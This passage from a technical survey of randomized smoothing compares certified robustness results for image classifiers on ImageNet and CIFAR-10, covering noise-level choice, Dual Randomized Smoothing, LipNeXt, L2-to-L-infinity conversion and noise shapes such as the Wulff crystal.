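| 1.0 | 54.3% | 0.50 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Diffusion model and BEiT | ImageNet and a larger set |
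| 2.0 | 19% | 1.00 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet |
| 2.0 | 28% | 1.00 | Salman and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet |
| 2.0 | 32.6% | 1.00 | Lei and colleagues, 2025 | Vision transformer (rRCM) | ImageNet |
| 3.0 | 12% | 1.00 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet |
| 3.0 | 20% | 1.00 | Salman and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet |
| 3.0 | 23.4% | 1.00 | Yang and others, 2021 | Ensemble | ImageNet |

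(For SmoothAdv, rRCM and the ensemble, the values of σ follow from the sampling ceiling and the reported clean accuracies.)

Better networks and more data have helped most at small radii. After 2019, the best certified accuracy rose by 15 percentage points at radius 0.5 but by only about three at radius 3.0. At radius 1.5, four quite different methods score between 38.1% and 40.0%. Most of these tests used 500 or 1,000 images, so differences of two or three points at the larger radii may be due to chance.

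### The trade-off in choosing σ

Certifying a radius r requires a top-class probability of at least Φ(r/σ). A larger σ lowers this requirement but also hides more of the image. The results of Carlini and colleagues at radius 1.0 show both effects. At σ = 0.25 the required probability is 0.99997, which 10,000 samples cannot establish even if they all agree, so certified accuracy is zero. At σ = 0.50 the requirement falls to 0.977, and 54.3% of images meet it with the correct class. At σ = 1.00 the requirement is only 0.841, but the noise hides so much of the image that only 42.0% qualify, and clean accuracy falls from 77.1% to 60.0%.

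In the table, the best noise level is half the radius for radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. This is not a general rule, because researchers usually test only σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, and a noise level that few have tried might work better at radius 3.0.

Large noise also affects classes unequally. Smoothing shrinks a class whose region is small and enclosed by others, and enlarges the surrounding classes. The one-dimensional classifier described earlier is an extreme case. It returns −1 only on an interval around zero, and smoothing with σ = 1 removes that class altogether. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) cite experiments in which this effect made accuracy uneven across classes in real image datasets.

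### Why σ cannot simply follow the input

The best noise level differs from image to image. A large σ can give a large radius for a photograph far from any decision boundary, while a photograph close to a boundary needs a small σ to be classified correctly. Computing the certificate at several noise levels and keeping the largest radius can make the result invalid, because the certificate at x assumes that the classifier uses the same σ at x + δ. If σ depends on the input, an adversary may be able to change it.

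Even a small change in σ matters in high dimension, because the length of the Gaussian noise vector is almost constant for a given σ. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, the length is about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. Reducing σ by 5%, to 0.475, lowers the typical length to 26.3, a drop of about four standard deviations. A base classifier could use the distance between the noisy copy and x to distinguish the two noise levels.

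Suppose f returns B inside a ball around x that contains 0.1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.5, and A everywhere else. At σ = 0.5 the top-class probability is 0.999, which would give a certified radius of 1.5 if the noise level were fixed. At σ = 0.475, about 80% of the copies fall inside the ball, so the smoothed classifier predicts B. If it uses σ = 0.5 at x and σ = 0.475 at a point right next to x, its prediction changes from A to B between the two points.

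Súkeník and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern. When the two noise levels differ, the worst-case classifier from the Neyman–Pearson argument separates the classes by a sphere instead of a flat boundary. If σ₀ is the noise level at x and σ₁ is a smaller one at another point, no certificate can connect the two points when σ₁/σ₀ is below roughly

1 − √(ln(1/(1 − p_A))/d).

For p_A = 0.999, this limit is 0.953 on CIFAR-10 and 0.994 for a 256 × 256 ImageNet image. The permitted difference between noise levels shrinks from 4.7% to 0.6%, in proportion to 1/√d. These values apply to points that are almost identical. When the points are farther apart, the adversary's shift uses up part of the same margin, so the noise levels have to be even closer.

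The distance between two typical images grows like √d, so larger images leave more room for σ to change gradually. But larger images also tolerate and need more noise, and a larger σ tightens the limit on how fast it may vary. Súkeník and colleagues find that the combined effect still forces the noise levels of two random test images towards equality at a rate of 1/√d.

"Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing" concludes that several earlier methods with input-dependent noise issued certificates without a valid proof. It proposes a method in which σ changes very slowly with the input and the radius calculation accounts for that change. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, the method eased some of the problems of a fixed σ, but according to the paper, the design still needs improvement.

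### Certifying the choice of σ

The limit concerns points with different noise levels, so a method can avoid it by keeping σ constant around each image and letting it change elsewhere. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (ICLR 2026) that the usual certificate is then valid. If σ is constant within a distance R_σ of x, and the ordinary certificate with that σ has radius R_c, the prediction cannot change within the smaller of the two distances. This is because the classifier inside that ball is an ordinary smoothed classifier with a fixed σ.

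To find R_σ, Sun and colleagues treat choosing the noise level as a separate classification problem. A second network, the variance estimator, assigns each image one of a few levels, such as 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. They smooth this network too, with a fixed noise level at least as large as the largest option.

1. Run CERTIFY on the variance estimator. This gives σ and the distance R_σ within which the choice of σ cannot change.
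2. Run CERTIFY on the image classifier with the chosen σ. This gives the class and the distance R_c.
3. Return the class with the smaller of R_σ and R_c as its radius.

Each run uses half of the failure probability α, so the chance that either certificate is false is at most α. Halving α lowers the sampling ceiling by only about 1%. The certified radius shrinks more for images near a border between two noise levels, because R_σ is small there even if the class itself is clear.

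To train the variance estimator, Sun and colleagues estimate the certified radius of every training image at each noise level, using just 100 samples. The training target for a level is proportional to the exponential of its radius, so that mistakes count most when they would reduce the radius most. If the radii at the three levels are 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle level gets a target of 0.71. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets only 0.36, because choosing another level would reduce the radius by only 0.1.

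For ImageNet, they used Carlini and colleagues' diffusion method with two noise levels, 0.50 and 1.00, and fine-tuned the classifier for the levels the estimator chose. They compared the result with Multiscale, an earlier method that combines several fixed noise levels and uses the largest that can certify the image. The percentages below are certified accuracies, all with 10,000 samples.

| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
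|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.50 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.00 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues report that Dual Randomized Smoothing achieves relative gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, or 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. A fixed σ of 0.50 does better than Dual Randomized Smoothing at each of these radii without fine-tuning, and a fixed σ of 1.00 does better at radius 2.0. With Dual Randomized Smoothing, though, one classifier covers the whole range, whereas a user of fixed noise has to decide in advance which radii matter.

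A perfect variance estimator would match or beat both fixed levels at every radius. The real one has to choose σ from a very noisy copy of the image, so it sometimes chooses badly or has a small radius itself. Its extra run also increased certification time on CIFAR-10 from 14.1 seconds per image with a fixed σ to 22.6 seconds.

### Average certified radius

The average certified radius is a common way to summarize a classifier's performance across all radii in a single score. It averages R over the test images, counting misclassified images as zero, and equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Dual Randomized Smoothing scores higher than the fixed σ of 0.50 on ImageNet, with at least 0.94 against about 0.89 (estimated from the table), but it certifies fewer images at every listed radius up to 1.5. Its higher score comes entirely from radii larger than any the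 fixed-σ classifier can certify.

The average also gives easy images too much weight. Raising an image's top-class probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to its radius, while bringing another image from no certificate to a probability of 0.6 adds only 0.25σ. A developer can therefore raise the average by neglecting difficult images and making the network more confident on easy ones.

A useless classifier can even get an arbitrarily high score. If f returns "cat" for every input, it is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images. Its prediction never changes under noise, so CERTIFY with 100,000 samples gives each of those images the maximum radius of 3.81σ, and the average certified radius is 0.38σ. At σ = 2 that is 0.76, while the noise-trained CIFAR-10 classifier of 2019 with σ = 1.00 averages about 0.5. Noise cannot reduce the accuracy of a constant classifier, so its score grows without limit as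 σ increases. The score also depends on the sampling budget, because taking ten times as many samples raises the maximum radius for easy images without any change to f.

Sun and colleagues refer to separate 2025 work by Sun and others that proposes new metrics for smoothing. Reporting certified accuracy at stated radii along with clean accuracy avoids the problem with the constant classifier, whose certified accuracy stays at 10% at every radius.

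### Deterministic certificates at equal radii

Networks with a built-in limit on their sensitivity can be certified without sampling. If moving the input a distance r changes the difference between any two class scores by at most K·r, then a lead of m points for the top class certifies a radius of m/K. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach from plain convolutional networks to residual ones.

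LipNeXt, a larger successor that Hu and colleagues also presented at ICLR 2026, has up to two billion parameters. Its main layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. Ordinary training updates don't normally keep the matrices orthogonal, so each update has to move from one orthogonal matrix to another. Hu and colleagues approximate these updates with little computation and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, the network shifts some of its channels by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, shifts (possibly with a change of sign) are the only convolutions that preserve all distances.

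On ImageNet, LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1.0, compared with 14.2% for the earlier residual design. Smoothing had already reached 37% at that radius with a ResNet-50 in 2019, and rRCM reached 51.2% when trained only on ImageNet. A second LipNeXt model, trained for smaller perturbations, has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 0.14. The smoothed ResNet-50 with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, so it certifies at least 49% at 0.14.

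The gap is much narrower on CIFAR-10. With synthetic training images from a diffusion model, LipNeXt certifies 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at radius 0.42. Carlini and colleagues' best fine-tuned classifier certifies 79.3% at radius 0.25 and 65.5% at radius 0.5. So the deterministic method is competitive for very small perturbations but falls behind as the radius grows.

Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, because up to 0.1% of its certificates may be false, and lowering this rate would take many more samples. The claim about samples is weak, because a much smaller failure probability hardly lowers the maximum radius even with the same number of samples. Their objection to the amount of computation is stronger, because LipNeXt needs one pass through the network to certify an image, while smoothing needs thousands. This is why most ImageNet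 results for smoothing come from at most 1,000 test images.

LipNeXt may also have room to improve. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making its layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off.

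## From an L2 radius to an L-infinity radius

A Gaussian certificate covers an L2 ball, while the most common attack model for images limits the L-infinity norm of the perturbation. The certificate still gives some protection against such attacks, because the L2 ball contains a smaller L-infinity ball, which is a cube.

### The √d conversion

Suppose the adversary may change each coordinate of the input by at most r. Each squared change is then at most r², and there are d of them, so

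‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) ≤ √(d·r²) = r√d.

A certified L2 radius of R also certifies an L-infinity radius of R/√d, where d is the input dimension. A perturbation with L-infinity norm r has an L2 norm of at most r√d, so the prediction cannot change as long as r√d is below R.

The L-infinity ball of radius R/√d is a cube whose corners lie at L2 distance exactly R from its center, so the corners of any larger cube would fall outside the certified L2 ball. Cohen and colleagues proved that no point outside that ball can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, so R/√d is also the largest L-infinity radius that Gaussian smoothing can certify from these two probabilities.

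When the adversary moves to a corner by brightening every value by r, the worst classifier is the one that compares the average of all the values with a threshold. Averaging cancels most of the noise. At σ = 0.5, the average of the 150,528 noisy values in a photograph has a standard deviation of 0.5/388, or a third of an intensity level. Brightening the whole picture by one level therefore moves the average by three standard deviations, which can reduce the probability of A from 0.99 to about 0.24.

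The conversion also works for the norms in between. The Lp norm of δ is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), which is the L2 norm for p = 2 and approaches the L-infinity norm as p grows. For p > 2, the power mean inequality gives

(average of |δᵢ|²)^(1/2) ≤ (average of |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p).

Multiplying both sides by √d gives ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d^(1/2 − 1/p) · ‖δ‖_p, so R certifies an Lp radius of R/d^(1/2 − 1/p). For p = 4, the divisor is 7.4 on CIFAR-10 and 19.7 for a 224 × 224 photograph. For p below 2, R is itself a certified Lp radius, because the L2 norm is never larger than the Lp norm. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) states the general formula and proves that a large class of other noise distributions has no better dependence on d.

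### The noise that benchmark radii require

Dividing by √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for the photograph, converts an L2 radius of 0.5 to an L-infinity radius of 2.3/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.33/255 for the photograph. Stored pixel values are multiples of 1/255, so the photograph's L-infinity ball contains no stored image other than the photograph itself.

For common L-infinity radii, the table gives the smallest σ that could certify the required L2 radius. With 100,000 samples, the certified L2 radius can be at most 3.81σ, so the smallest σ is the required L2 radius divided by 3.81.

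| L-infinity radius | L2 radius, CIFAR-10 | Smallest σ, CIFAR-10 | L2 radius, 224 × 224 | Smallest σ, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 3.04 | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

These noise levels are bare minimums, because at the ceiling every single vote has to agree.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 0.46 is severe. It pushes more than a quarter of mid-grey values past black or white. Cohen and colleagues show a hummingbird photograph at two sizes with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognize at 224 × 224 pixels but not at 56 × 56, and a CIFAR-10 image has only 32 × 32. A network trained on such noise can still do fairly well with ten classes. The 2019 model reaches 66% clean accuracy at σ = 0.50.

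At σ = 3.2, the standard deviation of the noise is more than three times the difference between black and white. A screen would show about seven in eight mid-grey values as fully off or fully on, and the photograph would look like coloured static. Averaging each block of 7 × 7 pixels still recovers the coarse content, because it divides the standard deviation of the noise by seven and leaves a 32 × 32 thumbnail with σ = 0.46. The large picture under this noise is therefore at least as informative as a CIFAR-sized version under the noise that CIFAR-10 needs.

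The usual ImageNet classifiers have σ of at most 1.00. With 100,000 samples, the largest L2 radius they can certify is 3.81, which converts to an L-infinity radius of 2.5/255, so none of them can certify 8/255 for any image.

### Certified L-infinity accuracy on CIFAR-10

Salman and colleagues used the conversion to compare their smoothed classifiers with methods designed for the L-infinity norm. They chose an L-infinity radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, which requires an L2 radius of 0.435. They had trained many classifiers with different noise levels, attack strengths and numbers of attack steps, some with extra data, and they picked the one with the highest certified accuracy at 0.435. It certified 68.2% of the test images at 2/255 and had a clean accuracy of 86.2%.

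The closest competitor was another smoothed classifier, by Carmon and others, with a certified accuracy of 63.8% and a clean accuracy of 80.7%. Among the deterministic methods, an ensemble by Wong and Kolter certified 63.6% but classified only 64.1% of clean images correctly. A single network of theirs certified 53.9%, and interval bound propagation, the simplest of the conservative methods, certified 50.0%.

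Part of the lead over the deterministic methods probably comes from extra training data. The best classifiers that Salman and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone certify 73% at an L2 radius of 0.25 and 58% at 0.5, so a classifier that reaches 68.2% at 0.435 almost certainly used extra images. Carmon and others had also used extra images. Choosing the best classifier by its test-set score also inflates that score, though with 10,000 test images probably by much less than the 4.4-point lead.

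The best deterministic methods for ReLU networks now train on a mixture of two losses. The loss under an actual attack underestimates the worst-case loss if the attack misses the worst perturbation, and the loss computed from interval bounds overestimates it. After training, an exact verifier checks each test image.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adds a teacher, a network of the same size trained only adversarially. The teacher for radius 2/255 correctly classifies 88% of clean images and 73% under a strong set of attacks, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of 500 sampled images within its time limit. The certifiable network is trained to match the teacher's internal features, while the interval bounds keep it easy to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*,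 instead train the network to match the teacher's class probabilities and apply the interval bounds separately.

The table gives accuracies in percent. The clean accuracies belong to the models for 2/255, and each method uses a separate model for 8/255.

| Method | Clean | Certified at 2/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing and conversion (Salman and colleagues, 2019) | 86.2 | 68.2 | 25 |
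| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues, 2026) | 79.2 | 65.1 | 35.8 |
| CC-Dist (De Palma, 2026) | 81.6 | 64.4 | 35.1 |
| Interval bounds alone, recent version | 67.5 | 56.0 | 35.3 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 40.4 |

At an L-infinity radius of 2/255, the 2019 smoothed classifier of Salman and colleagues still has a higher certified accuracy than every deterministic method in the 2026 comparisons. The best smoothed classifier of Carlini and colleagues, which came later, certifies 65.5% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5 and therefore at least as many at 2/255. Neither 2026 paper includes smoothing in its tables, and De Palma sets it aside as a technique that works best for the L2 norm. The comparison is uneven because Salman and colleagues used a 110-layer network and 100,000 noisy copies per image, while the ReLU networks of De Palma and of Melis and colleagues have seven layers. The smoothing certificates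 also have a small chance of being false, whereas those for the ReLU networks are certain.

At 8/255, smoothing is far behind. The best classifiers of Salman and colleagues certify 25% of images at an L2 radius of 1.75, just above the 1.74 that the conversion requires. A ball of that radius includes images in which one black pixel has turned white, which are far outside the L-infinity cube. The smoothed classifier has to withstand such changes to be certified against changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel value.

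SortNet leads at 8/255 because of its architecture. No output can change by more than the largest change to any input coordinate, so its guarantee holds directly in the L-infinity norm, with no factor of √d. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at this radius, and notes that networks like SortNet also improve with generated training images.

The ReLU methods are too close to rank at 8/255. Melis and colleagues score 0.8 points above the average of De Palma's six training runs, but his confidence intervals imply that single runs differ by about 0.5 points. A better verifier could raise the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy by at most 0.9 points, because the current one already certifies 35.8% and a strong set of attacks reduces the network's accuracy to 36.7%.

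On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 38.2% at 1/255, compared with 28.6% for the classifier of Cohen and colleagues under the same conversion. They give the lead as 8.2 points, but these figures differ by 9.6. They also rounded the required L2 radius of 1.52 down to 1.5. De Palma's method certifies 14.1% at 1/255 on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. The two tests are not equivalent because smaller images are harder to classify, but a smoothed classifier can use full-size images and a much larger network.

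### Doubling the resolution

The L2 radius R is proportional to σ, so it can grow with image size if larger images tolerate more noise. This growth can offset the factor √d, so smoothing doesn't necessarily get worse against L-infinity attacks as images get larger.

Cohen and colleagues prove that higher-resolution images can have a larger certified L2 radius. Their construction starts with a smoothed classifier g′ for images of k × k pixels, with base classifier f′ and noise level σ′. For images of 2k × 2k pixels, a new base classifier f averages every 2 × 2 block of pixels and then applies f′ to the smaller image. Smoothing f with σ = 2σ′ gives a classifier g that predicts the same class for a large image x as g′ does for its shrunken version x′, with twice the certified L2 radius.

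For the proof, add independent noise with standard deviation 2σ′ to every value of x. Each value of the shrunken image is an average of four noisy values, and the noise in it has variance

(4 · (2σ′)²)/4² = σ′².

The squares don't overlap, so the noise in different values of the shrunken image is independent. Shrinking a noisy copy of x therefore gives exactly the same distribution as adding noise with standard deviation σ′ to x′. It follows that f returns each class on noisy copies of x with the same probability as f′ on noisy copies of x′. Both smoothed classifiers have the same p_A and p_B, and because R is proportional to σ, the radius doubles. (The printed proof swaps the two noise levels halfway through, but the argument is sound.)

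The large image has four times as many coordinates, so √d doubles as well, and the converted L-infinity radius R/√d stays the same. The two classifiers are also equally robust in the L-infinity norm. If the adversary changes every value of the large image by at most r, the averages change by at most r. Conversely, the adversary can reproduce any change to a pixel of the small image by making the same change to all four corresponding pixels of the large one. In the L2 norm, copying the change this way doubles the perturbation's length, which is why the larger image gets a larger radius.

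The construction works for blocks of any size. The table starts from a 32 × 32 image with σ = 0.5 and keeps p_A at 0.99 throughout.

| Image size | √d | Scaled σ | L2 radius with scaled σ | L-infinity radius with scaled σ | L-infinity radius with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 55 | 0.5 | 1.16 | 5.4/255 | 5.4/255 |
| 64 × 64 | 111 | 1.0 | 2.33 | 5.4/255 | 2.7/255 |
| 224 × 224 | 388 | 3.5 | 8.14 | 5.4/255 | 0.76/255 |

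With fixed noise, p_A would normally rise as the image grows, because the same noise disturbs a larger picture less. This offsets part of the loss in the last column, but at σ = 0.5 the sampling ceiling still limits the photograph's certified L-infinity radius to 1.25/255.

*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) discusses the resolution argument and the √d loss together under the heading "Curse of Dimensionality". The two results are compatible because the resolution argument allows σ to grow with image size, while the √d loss compares radii at a given σ. The L-infinity radius depends on the ratio σ/√d, and therefore on how much noise the classifier can tolerate at a given image size.

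Adding coordinates doesn't always increase noise tolerance. If one pads a 32 × 32 image with a black border until it measures 224 × 224, the image tolerates no more noise than before, so R stays the same while R/√d falls to a seventh. In this case the loss comes only from the conversion, which has to assume that f may use every coordinate. If f ignores the border, changes there have no effect, and one can safely divide R by the original √d, about 55, instead of 388.

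Real photographs fall between these two cases. When Cohen and colleagues raised σ from 0.25 to 1.00, clean accuracy fell by roughly a third on ImageNet and two fifths on CIFAR-10. If a photograph seven times as wide tolerated seven times the noise, this increase on ImageNet would be equivalent to raising σ from 0.04 to 0.14 on CIFAR-10, where the model with σ = 0.12 still has a clean accuracy of 83%. The proposition does not imply such a match, because it concerns the same picture and the same labels at two resolutions. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, and telling them apart often takes fine detail that averaging over 7 × 7 blocks would remove.

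## Changing the shape of the noise

The factor √d comes from covering an L-infinity ball with a guarantee for the L2 norm. Noise suited to the L-infinity norm might avoid this factor, and Cohen and colleagues expected such noise to exist. For the L1 norm, researchers found noise that works better than Gaussian noise.

### Uniform noise and the L1 norm

An L1 adversary has a budget for the total change to the image. With a budget of 4.0, it can turn one black pixel white, which uses 3, or change 1,020 colour values by one intensity level each.

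Uniform noise adds an independent random number between −λ and λ to every coordinate, so the noisy copies of x fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. If the adversary shifts coordinate i by δᵢ, the cube moves and a share |δᵢ|/(2λ) of it leaves its old position. For a shift in several coordinates, the share outside is at most the sum of these shares, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). No class probability can change by more than that, so class A keeps its majority for every perturbation with an L1 norm below

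R = 2λ(p_A − ½).

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) credits this certificate to Lee and others, who published it in 2019 without experiments. Yang, Duan and colleagues compared it with certificates from Laplace noise, which earlier work had used for the L1 norm, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020). They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, and certified with 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at each L1 radius, using the best noise level for that radius.

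| Dataset and noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 43 | 27 | 18 |

Uniform noise also clearly outperformed Gaussian noise. Stability training, which penalizes the network for giving different outputs on a clean image and a noisy copy of it, raised the ImageNet results further, to 60% at radius 0.5 and 39% at radius 4.0.

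The radius formulas explain only part of this lead. Yang and colleagues prove that for independent noise with a log-concave density, which includes all three kinds, the tight L1 radius is the p_A quantile of the noise in one coordinate. In the worst case, the adversary puts the whole perturbation in a single coordinate and f depends only on that coordinate. The next table gives the resulting radii as multiples of σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate.

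| p_A | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| 0.999 | 1.73 | 3.09 | 4.39 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius up to a top-class probability of about 0.93, and beyond that the smallest. The reason is how fast the other classes can gain probability as the input moves. Let p be their combined probability, and let G(p) be the fastest rate at which a shift can raise it, per unit of length in the adversary's norm. By extending the slope proof of Salman and colleagues to other noise, Yang and colleagues show that

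R = ∫ dp/G(p), from p = 1 − p_A to p = ½.

For uniform noise in a cube, G is constant at 1/(2λ), and the integral is 2λ(p_A − ½) again. For Laplace noise, whose density falls off like e^(−|z|/λ), G(p) is p/λ. A very small p then grows very slowly at first, so confident predictions get large radii. (In 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues still refer to this paper for certificates with non-Gaussian noise.)

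Uniform noise cannot certify an L1 radius above √3σ, however confident f is, so a radius of 4.0 requires σ to exceed 2.3. Laplace noise with 100,000 samples could certify that radius at σ = 0.64. Uniform noise still certified more images at radius 4.0, and Yang and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to training. At equal σ, a fully connected network had the same clean accuracy under all three kinds of noise. With AlexNet, an early convolutional network, accuracy was much higher under uniform noise, and the difference was larger still with the wide residual network.

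To find out why, they rotated either the images or the noise in the 3,072-dimensional input space. Rotating the images reduced the advantage of uniform noise, and rotating the noise removed it. They conclude that convolutional layers, natural images and uniform noise happen to work well together. The range of noise levels they tried may also have contributed to the advantage at large radii, since they went up to 3.5 for cube-shaped noise but only up to 1.5 for other shapes.

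Uniform noise is the best choice for the L1 norm only among methods that add noise to the image. Levine and Feizi obtained substantially larger certificates on both datasets by splitting the range of pixel values at random instead. In the simplest version, they draw a split point s uniformly between 0 and 2λ, with 2λ at least 1, and replace each pixel value with the midpoint of the piece it falls into. If s exceeds 1, there is no split and every value becomes ½. An attack changes a coordinate's replacement only if s falls between the coordinate's original and attacked values, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). Adding up these probabilities gives the same bound as for uniform noise.

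The sum is a valid bound even if the split points of different coordinates depend on each other, so a single random number can determine all of them. Stored images have only 256 levels, which leaves 255 distinct split points when 2λ = 1. Levine and Feizi run the network once for each split point and compute the class probabilities exactly, so the certificate has no failure probability.

### The Wulff crystal

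To see why a cube suits the L1 norm, suppose the noise is uniform on some shape S with volume 1. When the adversary shifts the input, S moves with it and covers new points. The worst f assigns another class to all of these points, so the growth rate G is the new volume S covers per unit of movement. For a convex shape, this is the length of the step times the area of the shadow that S casts in the direction of movement. The adversary chooses the direction that maximizes this volume, and the defender wants a shape that minimizes that maximum.

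In two dimensions, we can calculate the swept area by hand. The table gives this area for the worst direction, per unit of the adversary's norm, for three shapes of area 1. The diamond is a square standing on one corner.

| Shape | L1 adversary | L2 adversary | L-infinity adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Disc | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Diamond | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

An L1 adversary does best by moving along an axis, the direction in which the square is narrowest. An L-infinity adversary can move both coordinates at once, along the diagonal, where the square is widest and the diamond is narrowest.

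Yang and colleagues identify the best shape in any dimension as the Wulff crystal, named after George Wulff, who proposed in 1901 that crystals take this form to minimize their surface energy. A soap bubble is round because a sphere has the least surface area for its volume. In a crystal, surface energy also depends on the direction the surface faces, so the lowest-energy shape can have flat sides.

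The Wulff crystal for an adversary is built from the arrows that run from the centre of the adversary's ball to its corners. It contains every point that can be reached by adding up these arrows, each multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, and is then scaled to the desired volume. For the L1 norm, the arrows lie along the axes and their sums fill a cube. For the L2 norm, every point on the ball's surface counts as a corner, and the crystal is a sphere. For the L-infinity norm, the crystal is a diamond in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron in three.

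The proof uses the fact that the swept volume in the worst direction is at least the average over the corners of the adversary's ball. This average is a Wulff surface energy, because each piece of surface contributes according to its orientation, and the Wulff crystal has the lowest such energy for its volume. The crystal's swept volume is also the same for every corner, so its worst case equals its average, and no other shape of the same volume has a smaller worst case.

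For non-uniform noise, the theorem concerns the contours along which the density is constant. Among symmetric densities whose contours enclose the same volumes, those with contours shaped like the Wulff crystal have the smallest growth rate at p = ½. This result covers only images that the smoothed classifier barely gets right. The rule can fail at high confidence, where the L1 table shows Laplace noise overtaking uniform noise even though its contours are L1 balls rather than cubes.

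### Nearly spherical noise for the L-infinity norm

An L-infinity ball in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so the matching crystal is a sum of 2^d arrows. Nobody has a simple description of this crystal for large d, and sampling from it is hard. But the crystal fits between two spheres whose radii differ by a factor of √2, and Yang and colleagues argue that a sphere works almost exactly as well in high dimension. Their argument is partly heuristic because it approximates the determinants of random matrices, but numerical checks agreed with it.

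They also calculate the swept volume of three standard shapes with volume 1 for large d.

| Shape | L1 adversary | L-infinity adversary | L-infinity, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1 | d | 3,072 |
| Sphere | 1.65 | 1.65√d | 91 |
| L1 ball | 2.72 | 2.17√d | 120 |

The comparison is fair to all three shapes because, at equal volume, their standard deviations per coordinate are also similar, between 0.24 and 0.29. The cube is ideal for the L1 norm but by far the worst shape for the L-infinity norm. If the adversary shifts every coordinate a little, each shift moves a small share of the cube outside its original position, and these shares add up over thousands of coordinates.

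On CIFAR-10, noise with spherical contours gave higher certified accuracy in the L-infinity norm than noise whose contours are cubes or L1 balls. The radius formulas give the same ranking. At σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Gaussian noise certifies an L-infinity radius of 5.4/255, Laplace noise 3.8/255, cube-shaped noise with an exponential tail 0.3/255, and uniform noise in a cube 0.1/255.

*Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which assesses noise by the magnitude it needs, also concludes that the Gaussian is an appropriate choice for the L-infinity norm as well as L2. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) disagree to some extent. In *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, they report better certificates than earlier work for the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, using new families of non-Gaussian noise.

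An earlier version of their paper had "Filling the soap bubbles" in its title. In high dimension, nearly all Gaussian noise lies in a thin shell around the image, like the skin of a bubble, and they wanted to move some of it towards the centre. Yang and colleagues found that, at equal σ and p_A, concentrating density at the centre only reduced the certified radius. In their CIFAR-10 experiments for the L2 norm, other noise with spherical contours at best matched the Gaussian.

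### A limit for independent noise

Kumar and colleagues proved that changing the noise's shape cannot remove the factor √d if the noise is independent across coordinates. They assume that every coordinate has the same distribution, symmetric around zero, with standard deviation σ and continuous support. They also assume that p_A is at least ½, p_A + p_B is at most 1, and the certificate uses only these two probabilities.

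The proof constructs a classifier that looks only at the sum of the coordinates.

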